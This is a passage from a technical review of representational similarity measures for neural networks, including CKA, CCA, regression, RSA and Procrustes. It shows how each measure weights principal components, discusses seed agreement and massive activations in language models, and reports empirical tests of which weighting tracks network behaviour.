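Changing an example affects only the triples that contain it, so changing 1 per cent of the examples can move the score by at most 0.03, however far those examples move, and changing 10 per cent can move it by at most 0.27. If two seeds had a low CKA but agreed on most triples, the disagreement would probably come from a small group of examples. If they also disagreed on many triples, the difference would be more serious, because ordinary images would have different neighbours in the two networks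 too.

### Training changes that make seeds agree

To test whether large networks need a dominant component, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the first component's share of the variance in a layer at each training step, and added a penalty to the training objective if that share exceeded 20 per cent. The penalty eliminated the block structure and made networks from different seeds more similar.

When networks were trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, for example from 94.4 to 94.5 per cent for ResNet-164. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100 (0.6 to 1.2 points) and when the networks trained on only 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 (0.7 to 1.4 points). The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty, which may account for part of these gains. Still, the results show that a network can classify images just as well without the idiosyncratic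 component.

Other changes to training had similar effects:

- Shake-Shake regularisation, which combines parallel branches of a network in random proportions during training, eliminated blocks at every size tested and made seeds more similar.
- Transfer learning, which starts from weights trained on other data, also made seeds more similar, but the largest network still had a block.
- Reducing the batch size from 128 images to 16 weakened the blocks, especially in deep networks.
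- Randomly altering the colours of training images weakened them too, as one would expect if background colour produces the dominant component.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that each of these changes may affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the blocks. Agreement between seeds could also change for unrelated reasons. For instance, transfer learning could make networks more alike simply because they start from the same trained weights.

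The penalty doesn't guarantee a high CKA. Suppose the first component has 20 per cent of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 80 components. If two networks share the 80 small components but not the first, their CKA is 0.17. The higher similarity after regularisation therefore suggests that either the largest remaining components agree better or the spectrum is much flatter than the penalty requires.

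### Dominant components in language models

Language models also have components that come from a few extreme values. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found an early example, high-variance neurons that they called "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 neurons accounted for 97 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random words. No neuron had comparable influence in Word2Vec or GloVe, older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. Timkey and van Schijndel suggested using the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different random seeds, to test whether rogue dimensions are a coincidence of particular models.

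Later work connected these neurons to massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in the text, often the first. Early layers produce these values, and later layers direct much of their attention to those positions. To measure how much of the variance massive activations produce, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded the activations of ten language models on Wikipedia text, mostly in the middle layer. After they subtracted the average activation, the first component accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

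The table gives the first component's share of the variance for five of the models. The last column is the lowest CKA that two copies could have if both had that share and exactly the same first component.

| Model | Variance on first component | Lowest possible CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.999999 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 0.995 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 0.93 |
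| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 0.84 |

In most of these models, two copies would have a nearly perfect CKA if they agreed on the first component alone. If their first components were unrelated, their CKA would be close to zero in the most extreme cases, even if all their other components matched.

Delisle and Tan trained several sparse autoencoders from different seeds on the activations of each language model, but did not vary the seeds of the language models themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that reconstructs activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In the five language models where the autoencoders disagreed most, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred in an autoencoder with another seed, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features. In these models, the first component accounted for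 93 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations.

This disagreement arises because an autoencoder can build the same large component from many different combinations of features. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training the autoencoders and added it back afterwards, at least 73 per cent of the top features recurred in every affected model. The experiment shows that one component dominates. It doesn't show whether language models trained from different seeds share that component, because the language model, and therefore its first component, was the same throughout.

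Copies of a model trained from different seeds may have almost the same first u vector, because every text has a first position and every copy may have its massive activations there. This agreement would reveal very little about how the copies represent language. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, so two copies of that model could have a CKA close to 1 merely because both have massive activations at the first token of each text. Leaving out the first position doesn't always remove the dominant component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component's share was still 99.7 per cent.

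Massive activations could also account for some of the agreement between copies of Pythia-160m. Kapoor and colleagues compared whole sentences, so the effect depends on how one combines the tokens. If a sentence's representation is the average over its tokens, one massive activation has less weight in a longer sentence, so the largest component may mostly reflect sentence length. Researchers could use the PolyPythias models to check whether copies still agree after excluding the positions with massive activations.

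A model can depend on a dominant component in one layer and not in another. GPT-2 and XLNet barely depend on the rogue dimensions in their last layers, but Delisle and Tan cite work in which removing the weights that create massive activations in early layers severely damaged the model. The component's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 per cent in two earlier layers and 11 per cent in the last.

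### Which large components seeds share

A component's size doesn't reliably predict whether different seeds share it. The roughly ten large components that Kornblith and colleagues found in two networks agreed well, while the far more dominant components in large ResNets did not. A component that differs between seeds can still reflect a real feature of the photographs, such as a blue or white background.

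The amount of training data relative to network size seems to matter most for image classifiers. All the networks with blocks were large for their datasets, and shrinking the dataset produced blocks in smaller networks. The training method also matters, because large networks can be trained in other ways without developing blocks.

Whether the largest component differs between seeds also depends on what it represents. The labels make every network separate the classes, but they don't determine which background colour produces large activations, so that colour can vary with the seed. In language models, the first position could likewise lead networks to share a component, because it is the same for every seed.

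High kurtosis in a component's scores shows that a few examples produce the component. The kurtosis is 1 if the component splits the examples evenly, 18 if it separates 5 per cent of them from the rest, and 98 if it separates 1 per cent. Kurtosis does not show whether the same examples produce the component in another network. Checking this requires comparing the seeds both with and without those examples. If agreement rises when they are removed, the networks differed mainly in which examples they gave extreme scores. If it falls, the extreme examples were responsible for much of the apparent similarity.

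## How each similarity measure weights the components

In networks with block structure, linear CKA depends almost entirely on the first principal component. A measure that weights the components differently could give the same two networks a very different score. Most of the common measures are weighted sums over the same table of numbers, so their weights can be compared directly.

### The table of overlaps

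Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the first network's Gram matrix, XXᵀ, and let μⱼ and wⱼ be those of the second network's, YYᵀ. The overlap between component i of the first network and component j of the second is

Mᵢⱼ = (uᵢᵀwⱼ)².

Each entry of M is 1 if the two components it compares are the same pattern across examples and 0 if the patterns are perpendicular. The entries in row i add up to the squared length of the part of uᵢ in the span of the second network's components. This sum is at most 1, and reaches 1 when some weighted sum of the second network's neurons reproduces component i exactly.

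M contains no information about variance. The measures differ mainly in how they bring the eigenvalues back in.

### CCA and singular-vector CCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a weighting of the first network's neurons and a weighting of the second's that give two lists of values with the highest possible correlation. It then finds the next best pair of lists, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. These canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The mean of their squares is

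mean squared CCA = ΣᵢΣⱼ Mᵢⱼ / p,

where p is the number of components in the narrower network. Every component has the same weight, so one with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the largest. Some researchers average the correlations without squaring them. That version depends on the same angles but is not a sum over M.

Equal weighting makes CCA fragile, because a little noise can completely change the direction of a component with almost no variance. Raghu and colleagues therefore introduced singular-vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017, which discards each network's smallest components before applying CCA. They recommended keeping enough components to explain 99 per cent of the variance. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep the ten largest components of each network, so their score is the sum of the entries in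 a ten-by-ten block of M, divided by ten. Both versions weight the remaining components equally. A component just above the cut-off in one network and just below it in the other counts as missing from the second.

### Regression and projection-weighted CCA

Linear regression predicts the first network's neurons from weighted sums of the second's. The proportion of variance it explains is

R² = Σᵢ λᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ λᵢ.

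The regression score is an average of the row sums of M, weighted by the first network's eigenvalues. The second network's eigenvalues do not appear, because regression can amplify a weak signal by any amount. A large component of the first network therefore counts as fully explained even if it is the smallest component of the second. Swapping the two networks generally changes the score.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, also takes its weights from one network. It averages the canonical correlations, weighting each by the sum of the absolute inner products between its canonical pattern and the network's neurons. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into linear regression.

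PWCCA sums absolute values instead of squares, so its score depends on how a component is spread over neurons. If a canonical pattern coincides with component i, its weight is √λᵢ times the sum of the absolute entries of vᵢ. This sum is 1 if a single neuron carries the component and 8 if 64 neurons carry it equally. Of two components with the same variance, the one spread over 64 neurons therefore gets eight times the weight of the one carried by a single neuron. A rotation can turn one case into the other, so PWCCA, unlike the other measures here, changes under rotation.

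### Linear CKA

Linear CKA weights each overlap by the variances of both components:

CKA = ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢμⱼMᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

If two networks have the same spectrum, a shared component with the same eigenvalue in both contributes λᵢ²/Σⱼλⱼ² to linear CKA. The same squared weighting determines the pattern of distances between examples. If every eigenvalue is set to 1, linear CKA becomes mean squared CCA, apart from a constant factor when the networks have different numbers of components.

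The canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, gives a continuous range of measures between these extremes. It replaces each eigenvalue λ with the weight λ/(λ + κ), where κ is a constant the researcher chooses. Eigenvalues far above κ all get a weight close to 1, while those far below it get weights proportional to their size. With suitable normalisation, κ = 0 gives CCA and a very large κ gives linear CKA. Regularising only one of the two representations leads to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues, who derived these limits, advise against using the canonical ridge for exploratory work because the measured similarity depends on κ, which has no obvious right value.

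### RSA

Representational similarity analysis is a family of methods. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes each method by an inner function, which compares pairs of examples within each network to produce a table, and an outer function, which compares the two networks' tables. A common choice is Euclidean distance for the inner function and correlation for the outer one.

The squared distance between examples i and j is gᵢᵢ + gⱼⱼ − 2gᵢⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is an entry of the Gram matrix. Subtracting each row's mean from the table of squared distances, and then each column's mean, removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the Gram matrix. The cosine between two tables centred this way is exactly linear CKA. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) pointed out this connection,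 and *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) notes that it also holds for nonlinear variants.

Typical implementations of RSA leave out this centring, which can make a large difference. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data to reach chosen values of RSA and CKA at the same time. Without centring, a high score on one did not guarantee a high score on the other, whether they compared the distance tables by cosine or by correlation. With centring and the cosine, the two scores agreed.

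The gap comes from the terms gᵢᵢ and gⱼⱼ, which measure how far each example lies from the average of all examples. They matter most for components with heavy tails. For independent components with kurtosis κ, these terms produce a fraction (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the variation in squared distances between pairs. This fraction is 0 for a component that splits the examples evenly, 50 per cent for a normally distributed one, and 89 per cent for one that separates 5 per cent of the examples from the rest. In the variance of uncentred squared distances, this last component has 9.5 times the weight of an even split with the same eigenvalue. Linear CKA weights the two equally, so uncentred RSA is even more sensitive than linear CKA to a few extreme images.

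Many neuroscientists use Spearman correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks. The original proposal for RSA also used it, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). Ranks depend on all the components jointly, so this version of RSA has no formula in terms of M.

### Procrustes distance and NBS

Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other. Its square is

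min ‖X − YQ‖² = Σᵢλᵢ + Σⱼμⱼ − 2S,

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, or equivalently of the matrix with entries √λᵢ√μⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ). If the networks have different widths, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. Dividing S by the total variances gives normalised Bures similarity:

NBS = S / √(Σᵢλᵢ · Σⱼμⱼ).

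NBS is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, which is the smallest angle between X and any rotated version of Y when each is treated as a single vector. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved this equality in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. It connects earlier work on NBS, which is defined directly from the two Gram matrices without aligning neurons, with work on Procrustes distance, which requires finding the best alignment.

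The numerator of CKA is the sum of the *squares* of the same singular values. Squaring exaggerates the difference between large and small ones, so CKA depends more on the large components.

NBS is not generally a sum over squared overlaps, but it is never smaller than one. Harvey and colleagues show that

NBS ≥ ΣᵢΣⱼ √(λᵢμⱼ) Mᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢλᵢ · Σⱼμⱼ),

with equality if, for example, every component of one network either coincides with a component of the other or is perpendicular to all of them. As a rule of thumb, NBS therefore weights an overlap by the square root of the product of the two eigenvalues, where CKA uses the product itself. For matching spectra, this means weighting by variance instead of squared variance.

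### One spectrum, three kinds of agreement

Suppose two networks each have four components, with eigenvalues 100, 25, 4 and 1. In the first case, they share the two largest components, and the remaining two in each network are perpendicular to every component of the other network. In the second case, they share only the two smallest. In the third, they share all four patterns, but the eigenvalues are in reverse order, so the largest component of one network is the smallest of the other.

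| Measure | Two largest shared | Two smallest shared | All shared, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Linear regression | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| NBS | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

CCA cannot distinguish the first two cases, which was the 2019 paper's objection to it. SVCCA does little better here because its 99 per cent threshold keeps three of the four components, and those three count equally. With a 90 per cent threshold, it would keep only two and score the first two cases 1 and 0.

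Regression and NBS agree in the first two cases, where both equal the share of variance in the shared components. They differ in the third because the regression score doesn't depend on the predicting network's eigenvalues. It can therefore be 1 even when the distances between examples are very different in the two networks.

The canonical ridge moves gradually from CCA to CKA as κ increases. In the first case, the version that ends at CKA gives 0.5 for κ = 0, 0.68 for κ = 1 and 0.94 for κ = 10, and approaches 0.998 as κ grows. Choosing among these values requires a judgement about how much a component with 3 per cent of the variance should matter, which cannot be derived from the formulas.

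### Three invariances

Researchers often classify similarity measures by which changes to a representation leave the score the same. The table covers invertible linear maps, orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections, which include reordering the neurons) and isotropic scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number.

| Measure | Weight on overlap Mᵢⱼ | Invertible linear maps | Orthogonal maps | Isotropic scaling |
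|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | Equal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Equal above the cut-off | Only if the same subspace remains | Yes | Yes |
| Regression of X on Y | λᵢ | For Y only | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No fixed weight, depends on neurons | No | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | λᵢμⱼ | No | Yes | Yes |
| RSA, correlated Euclidean distances | λᵢμⱼ for squared distances, if centred | No | Yes | Yes |
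| NBS | Roughly √(λᵢμⱼ) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Depends on S, like NBS | No | Yes | Only if normalised |

No similarity measure can ignore both rotations and the scale of individual neurons while still depending on the variance of the components. By the singular value decomposition, every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignores all three steps therefore ignores every invertible linear map, including those that change the components' variance. Standardising the neurons before computing CKA does not avoid this limit, because the result then depends on which axes the neurons define and so no longer ignores rotations.

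A similarity measure can also be invariant to too many transformations. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is unchanged by any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if every layer of a network is invertible, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish them.

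### Why training respects rotations

Kornblith and colleagues' case for ignoring rotations but not stretching rests on how gradient descent learns, and a single layer of weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose a layer's activations X pass through weights W to give XW, and let E be the gradient of the loss with respect to this output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηXᵀE from the weights, so the output changes by

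−ηXXᵀE.

Now replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is invertible. The output is the same as before, but the next step changes it by

−ηXAAᵀXᵀE.

The two changes are guaranteed to agree if AAᵀ is the identity, that is, if A is a rotation or reflection. If A stretches one neuron tenfold, that neuron's contribution to the change becomes a hundred times larger, so the two versions of the network will learn different things from further training even though they currently compute the same function.

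The argument also depends on the starting weights having no preferred direction, as when they are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Training on rotated activations then produces the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals, which is not true for an arbitrary linear map. Kornblith and colleagues add that the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, is further evidence that scale affects learning.

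This argument holds for plain gradient descent but not for every training method. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so rotating the activations changes how the network learns. The argument is also only about how networks learn, so it gives no reason to prefer a measure that takes variance into account when comparing what trained networks have learned.

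### When there are more neurons than examples

A more practical problem is that invariance to invertible linear maps can make a measure uninformative. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every layer that has full-rank activations and at least as many neurons as there are examples.

Let X and Y be two tables with n rows and p columns, where p ≥ n, and suppose that the rows of each table are linearly independent. The proof has three steps:

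1. Add p − n further rows to X so that it becomes an invertible square matrix X′. This is always possible because the existing rows are independent. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
2. Let A be the inverse of X′ multiplied by Y′. A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. Keep only the first n rows of this equation, which say that XA = Y.

So an invertible linear map A turns X into Y exactly, whatever the two networks have learned. If the measure s is invariant to such maps, then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third representation Z.

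Centring lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, and the same argument applies with n − 1 in place of n. Two layers that each have three components therefore always have a mean squared CCA of 1 on four photographs.

Convolutional layers can easily meet the theorem's conditions, because they compute each filter at many positions and so can have more neurons than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a comparison to require more examples than training did.

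The problem grows gradually as the number of neurons approaches the number of examples. If we shuffle the rows of one table so that they no longer match the rows of the other, every overlap Mᵢⱼ averages exactly 1/(n − 1). Mean squared CCA then averages p/(n − 1), where p is now the number of components in the wider network. With 512 components and 1,001 images, two unrelated representations score 0.51 on average.

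CKA also has a chance level, which under the same shuffling averages √(DₓDᵧ)/(n − 1), where Dₓ and Dᵧ are the participation ratios of the two spectra. With n = 1,001 images and both ratios equal to 20, the average is 0.02, however many neurons the layers have. The chance level therefore stays low when a few components are much larger than the rest, but it can grow with the number of neurons when the spectrum is flat. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that, for uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the chance level of CKA grows in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of examples. It also reports that Procrustes scores have a chance level that depends on width.

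Giving small components more weight raises the chance level. For two unrelated representations with 100 equally large components and 10,000 examples, CKA is about 0.01 and NBS about 0.085.

Recording too few neurons causes the opposite error. Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area, and Kang and colleagues show that this makes both CCA and CKA too low on average. Sampling leaves components with large enough eigenvalues nearly intact, but it mixes smaller ones together until they bear little relation to those of the whole population. When Kang and colleagues sampled from the activations of a ResNet-18, smaller samples preserved fewer components. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so the problem mainly affects comparisons with brains.

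### Replacing one component with noise

Cloos and colleagues derived how much each component matters by damaging one component at a time. They copy a representation X, replacing the scores on component k with random noise of the same variance and leaving the other components unchanged. With many examples, the noise is nearly perpendicular to every component of the original. The table M then has ones on its diagonal except at position k, where the entry is near zero, as are all the off-diagonal entries.

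Since the eigenvalues are approximately unchanged, the formula for CKA gives

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σᵢλᵢ².

For NBS, the matrix whose singular values we need is approximately diagonal, with entries λᵢ and a zero in position k. Its singular values add up to the total variance minus λₖ, so

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σᵢλᵢ.

The loss in CKA is quadratic in the component's variance, and the loss in NBS is linear. Cloos and colleagues checked both formulas on five sets of recordings from monkey brains, and the measured scores closely followed the predictions.

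They also studied a score based on the angular Procrustes distance. It rescales the angle so that 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular:

angular Procrustes score = 1 − (2/π)·arccos(NBS).

The arccosine is steep near 1. If NBS is 1 − x for a small x, the angle is about √(2x), so the angular score falls by about 0.9√x. Losing a component with 1 per cent of the variance therefore lowers NBS by 0.01 and the angular score by 0.09. When NBS is close to zero, the arccosine is nearly a straight line, and the angular score is no longer more sensitive than NBS.

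The table applies the formulas to the spectrum from the earlier example.

| Eigenvalue of the replaced component | Fall in CKA | Fall in NBS | Fall in angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

Replacing the component with eigenvalue 4 barely changes CKA but lowers the angular score by 0.16. However, the arccosine adds no information to NBS, because the angular score always rises when NBS rises and so ranks any set of network pairs in the same order. The extra sensitivity matters when researchers average scores, compare differences between them or set a threshold for similarity. CKA and NBS differ more fundamentally, because they can rank the same pairs differently.

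Deleting a component lowers the score less than replacing it with noise, because the copy loses a pattern without gaining an unrelated one. If the copy lacks component k, each approximate score above becomes its square root, so for a small component the score drops by about half as much.

### Which high scores imply others

If CKA or NBS is exactly 1, the two Gram matrices are proportional, so CCA, regression and RSA on Euclidean distances must also give perfect scores. Real networks never reach 1, and fewer of these implications hold when scores are only close to 1.

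A high NBS guarantees a high regression score. The best rotation of Y, multiplied by the best constant, explains a proportion NBS² of the variance in X. Regression can use any linear map, including this one, so it explains at least as much:

R² ≥ NBS².

An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to an NBS of 0.988, so R² is at least 0.975 whichever representation is used to predict the other. This bound applies to ordinary regression scored on the data used to fit it. Cloos and colleagues found that scores from regression with regularisation and cross-validation, which tests the fitted map on new experimental conditions, could be unrelated to the angular Procrustes score. Even for ordinary regression, a high R² does not guarantee a high NBS. In the example with reversed eigenvalues, R² is 1 and NBS is 0.31.

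NBS and CKA are less closely related. Cloos and colleagues optimised artificial data to reach many combinations of angular Procrustes and CKA scores relative to one set of brain recordings. Data with a high angular Procrustes score always had a high CKA score, but data with a high CKA score could have a much lower angular Procrustes score.

The second half of this finding holds generally. With the earlier spectrum of one component of variance 10 and a thousand of variance 0.1, two networks that share only the large component have a CKA of 0.91 and an NBS of 0.09.

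Which measure gives the higher score depends on the data. If the same two networks share the thousand small components but not the large one, the scores swap to 0.91 for NBS and 0.09 for CKA. Block structure could produce this case if large networks differ only in which background colour dominates.

Whether a high NBS implies a high CKA depends on how many components hold the variance. Harvey and colleagues use the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities from quantum information theory to relate NBS to a variant of CKA. The same inequalities also imply that

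CKA² ≥ 1 − 2D(1 − NBS²),

where D is the participation ratio of either network. For an NBS of 0.99 and a participation ratio of 5, CKA must be at least 0.89. For a participation ratio of 50, the right-hand side is roughly zero or below and the bound says almost nothing. The implication that Cloos and colleagues observed is therefore safest for representations dominated by a few components.

Harvey and colleagues prove that NBS² is at least CKA divided by the rank, if both representations have the same rank. A CKA of 0.998 therefore means that NBS is at least about 0.5 with four components, but only at least 0.04 with 500. In their simulations with random matrices, the two scores often differed by a factor of two or three.

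Two networks can have a high CCA score without sharing their largest principal components. For example, if each network has 100 components and their mean squared CCA correlation is 0.9, they could share the 90 smallest components and none of the ten largest. Their regression and CKA scores could then both be close to zero.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure matters less for networks that solve hard tasks with no redundant neurons, because if two such networks match linearly, their individual neurons must match too. But in ReLU networks, matched neurons can still differ in scale. Two ReLU networks could therefore compute the same function with the same four uncorrelated neurons, but with the neurons' variances in reverse order. They would have a regression score of 1 and a CKA of 0.04, as in the earlier example with reversed eigenvalues. For softplus networks, the theorem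 also fixes each neuron's scale, which rules out this example.

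## Tests of whether weighting large components is the right choice

The formulas show how much each measure weights a component, but not which weighting is right. To judge that, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity they already know or assume. In 2019 they inferred it from each layer's position in its network. Later tests used what a network can do, and several were less favourable to CKA.

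### Matching layers between seeds

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if the two layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so each search had nine candidates and a random guess would be right 11 per cent of the time.

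| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |

Weighting by variance is not enough to pass the test, although the table appears to favour it strongly. Linear HSIC is the numerator of linear CKA, up to a constant, so it weights components in exactly the same way. It does badly because it doesn't correct for the overall size of the activations, so layers throughout the network get matched to those with large activations.

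Weighting large components may not be necessary either. If we count each filter at each position as a neuron, the first two layers of this network have 16,384 neurons each and the last has 64. For the 50,000 training images used in the comparison, the formula for chance levels gives an average mean squared CCA of 0.33 between a layer with 16,384 components and any unrelated layer, but 0.001 between two unrelated layers with 64 components. CCA could therefore fail simply because it gives wide layers higher scores with any layer. A measure that picked the same layer every time would score 11.1 per cent, as PWCCA did.

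A second experiment removes the difference in width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German, then compared the 12 sublayers of the encoder, which all have the same width, on 75,804 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct matches at four points within each sublayer. Random guessing would be right 8 per cent of the time.

| Measure | After normalisation | After channel scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the shortcut |
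|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Mean squared CCA | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

Every measure now does far better than chance, and mean squared CCA, which weights all components equally, beats linear CKA at three of the four points. So the poor results for CCA in the convolutional network don't show that equal weighting is wrong.

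The exception, though, supports the 2019 claim that scale is consistent between networks. Between the first and second points, the network multiplies each channel by a learned constant. This can't change the CCA scores, but it raises linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent, so the learned scales must be similar enough across seeds to help identify the layer.

### What the matching test presupposes

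One objection is that the test is circular. Kornblith and colleagues treat it as intuitive that networks trained from different initialisations "should be similar to each other". If different seeds in fact produce different representations, measures that miss the difference will score better on the test.

The test doesn't require corresponding layers to be very similar, only more similar to each other than to the other layers. CKA matches them 99 per cent of the time, which no measure could do if they had nothing distinctive in common. Its success is therefore evidence for the assumption behind the test.

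But corresponding layers could share distinctive features that have little to do with what they learned. The nine convolutional layers have five different sizes, so matching them by number of neurons and guessing whenever there was a tie would be right 56 per cent of the time on average, which is better than linear regression. CKA doesn't count neurons, but it could still benefit from other properties that the architecture gives each layer. Repeating the test on untrained networks would show how much of CKA's accuracy depends on training.

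### Removing components from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed a different standard, that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

The first test compared copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, since it put the two seventh layers closer together than layers 4 and 7 of one copy. Procrustes distance did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

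PWCCA had passed the matching test on Transformers, but the two results are compatible because the matching test compares only distances between networks. PWCCA can rank the other network's layers correctly even if it assigns all of them large distances.

Ding and colleagues took BERT's last layer, which has 768 neurons, and removed its principal components one at a time, smallest first. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the remaining components whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. They also recorded the distance each measure gave between the reduced representation and the original. Their threshold was the distance the same measure gives between networks trained from two different seeds.

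| Measure | Components removed when the distance passed the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent with all the components, and guessing would give 50 per cent. So a layer that had lost more than half of its useful information about sentiment was still closer to the original, as measured by CKA, than a copy trained from another seed.

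To see how this can happen, suppose the eigenvalues of the 768 components are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping only the largest 23 removes 97 per cent of the components and 48 per cent of the variance. NBS between the original representation and the reduced one is 0.72, but CKA is still 0.987 because it depends on squared eigenvalues.

The probe scored 13 points above chance using only the 23 large components that remained, and the other 745 together added only 17 points. Individually, the large components were much more useful than the others, but the others together contributed too much to ignore, and CKA nearly ignores them.

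Because Ding and colleagues removed the smallest components first, their test could only detect measures that give too little weight to them. If they had started with the largest, CKA would have fallen at once, whether or not the probe needed those components, and the test might have shown CKA to be too sensitive.

### Comparing scores with behaviour

A threshold based on seeds has the same weakness as the matching test, because it treats differences between seeds as noise. Ding and colleagues therefore built benchmarks that do not assume this. They collected a set of representations and chose the one with the best accuracy on some task as a reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy. A good distance measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives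 the rank correlations for language models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and removed components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
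| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA does best when the main difference is depth, and PWCCA when the difference lies in small components. Procrustes distance is close to the best measure on each of the first four benchmarks, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better measures. Its average correlation on the language benchmarks is only slightly higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and a different mix of tasks could change the ranking.

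The fourth benchmark, the most relevant to seeds, uses 100 copies of BERT that start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the seed for fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training. The task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies do about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on pairs where shared words suggest an implication that doesn't hold, their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Ding and colleagues computed all three measures from the representations of ordinary sentences, yet each measure partly predicted these differences in accuracy. For most layers PWCCA predicted them best and CKA worst, and the gaps between the measures were statistically significant.

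Some of the variation between seeds reflects real differences in behaviour, which strengthens the objection to the matching test. A measure that matches layers more reliably by discarding this variation also loses useful information.

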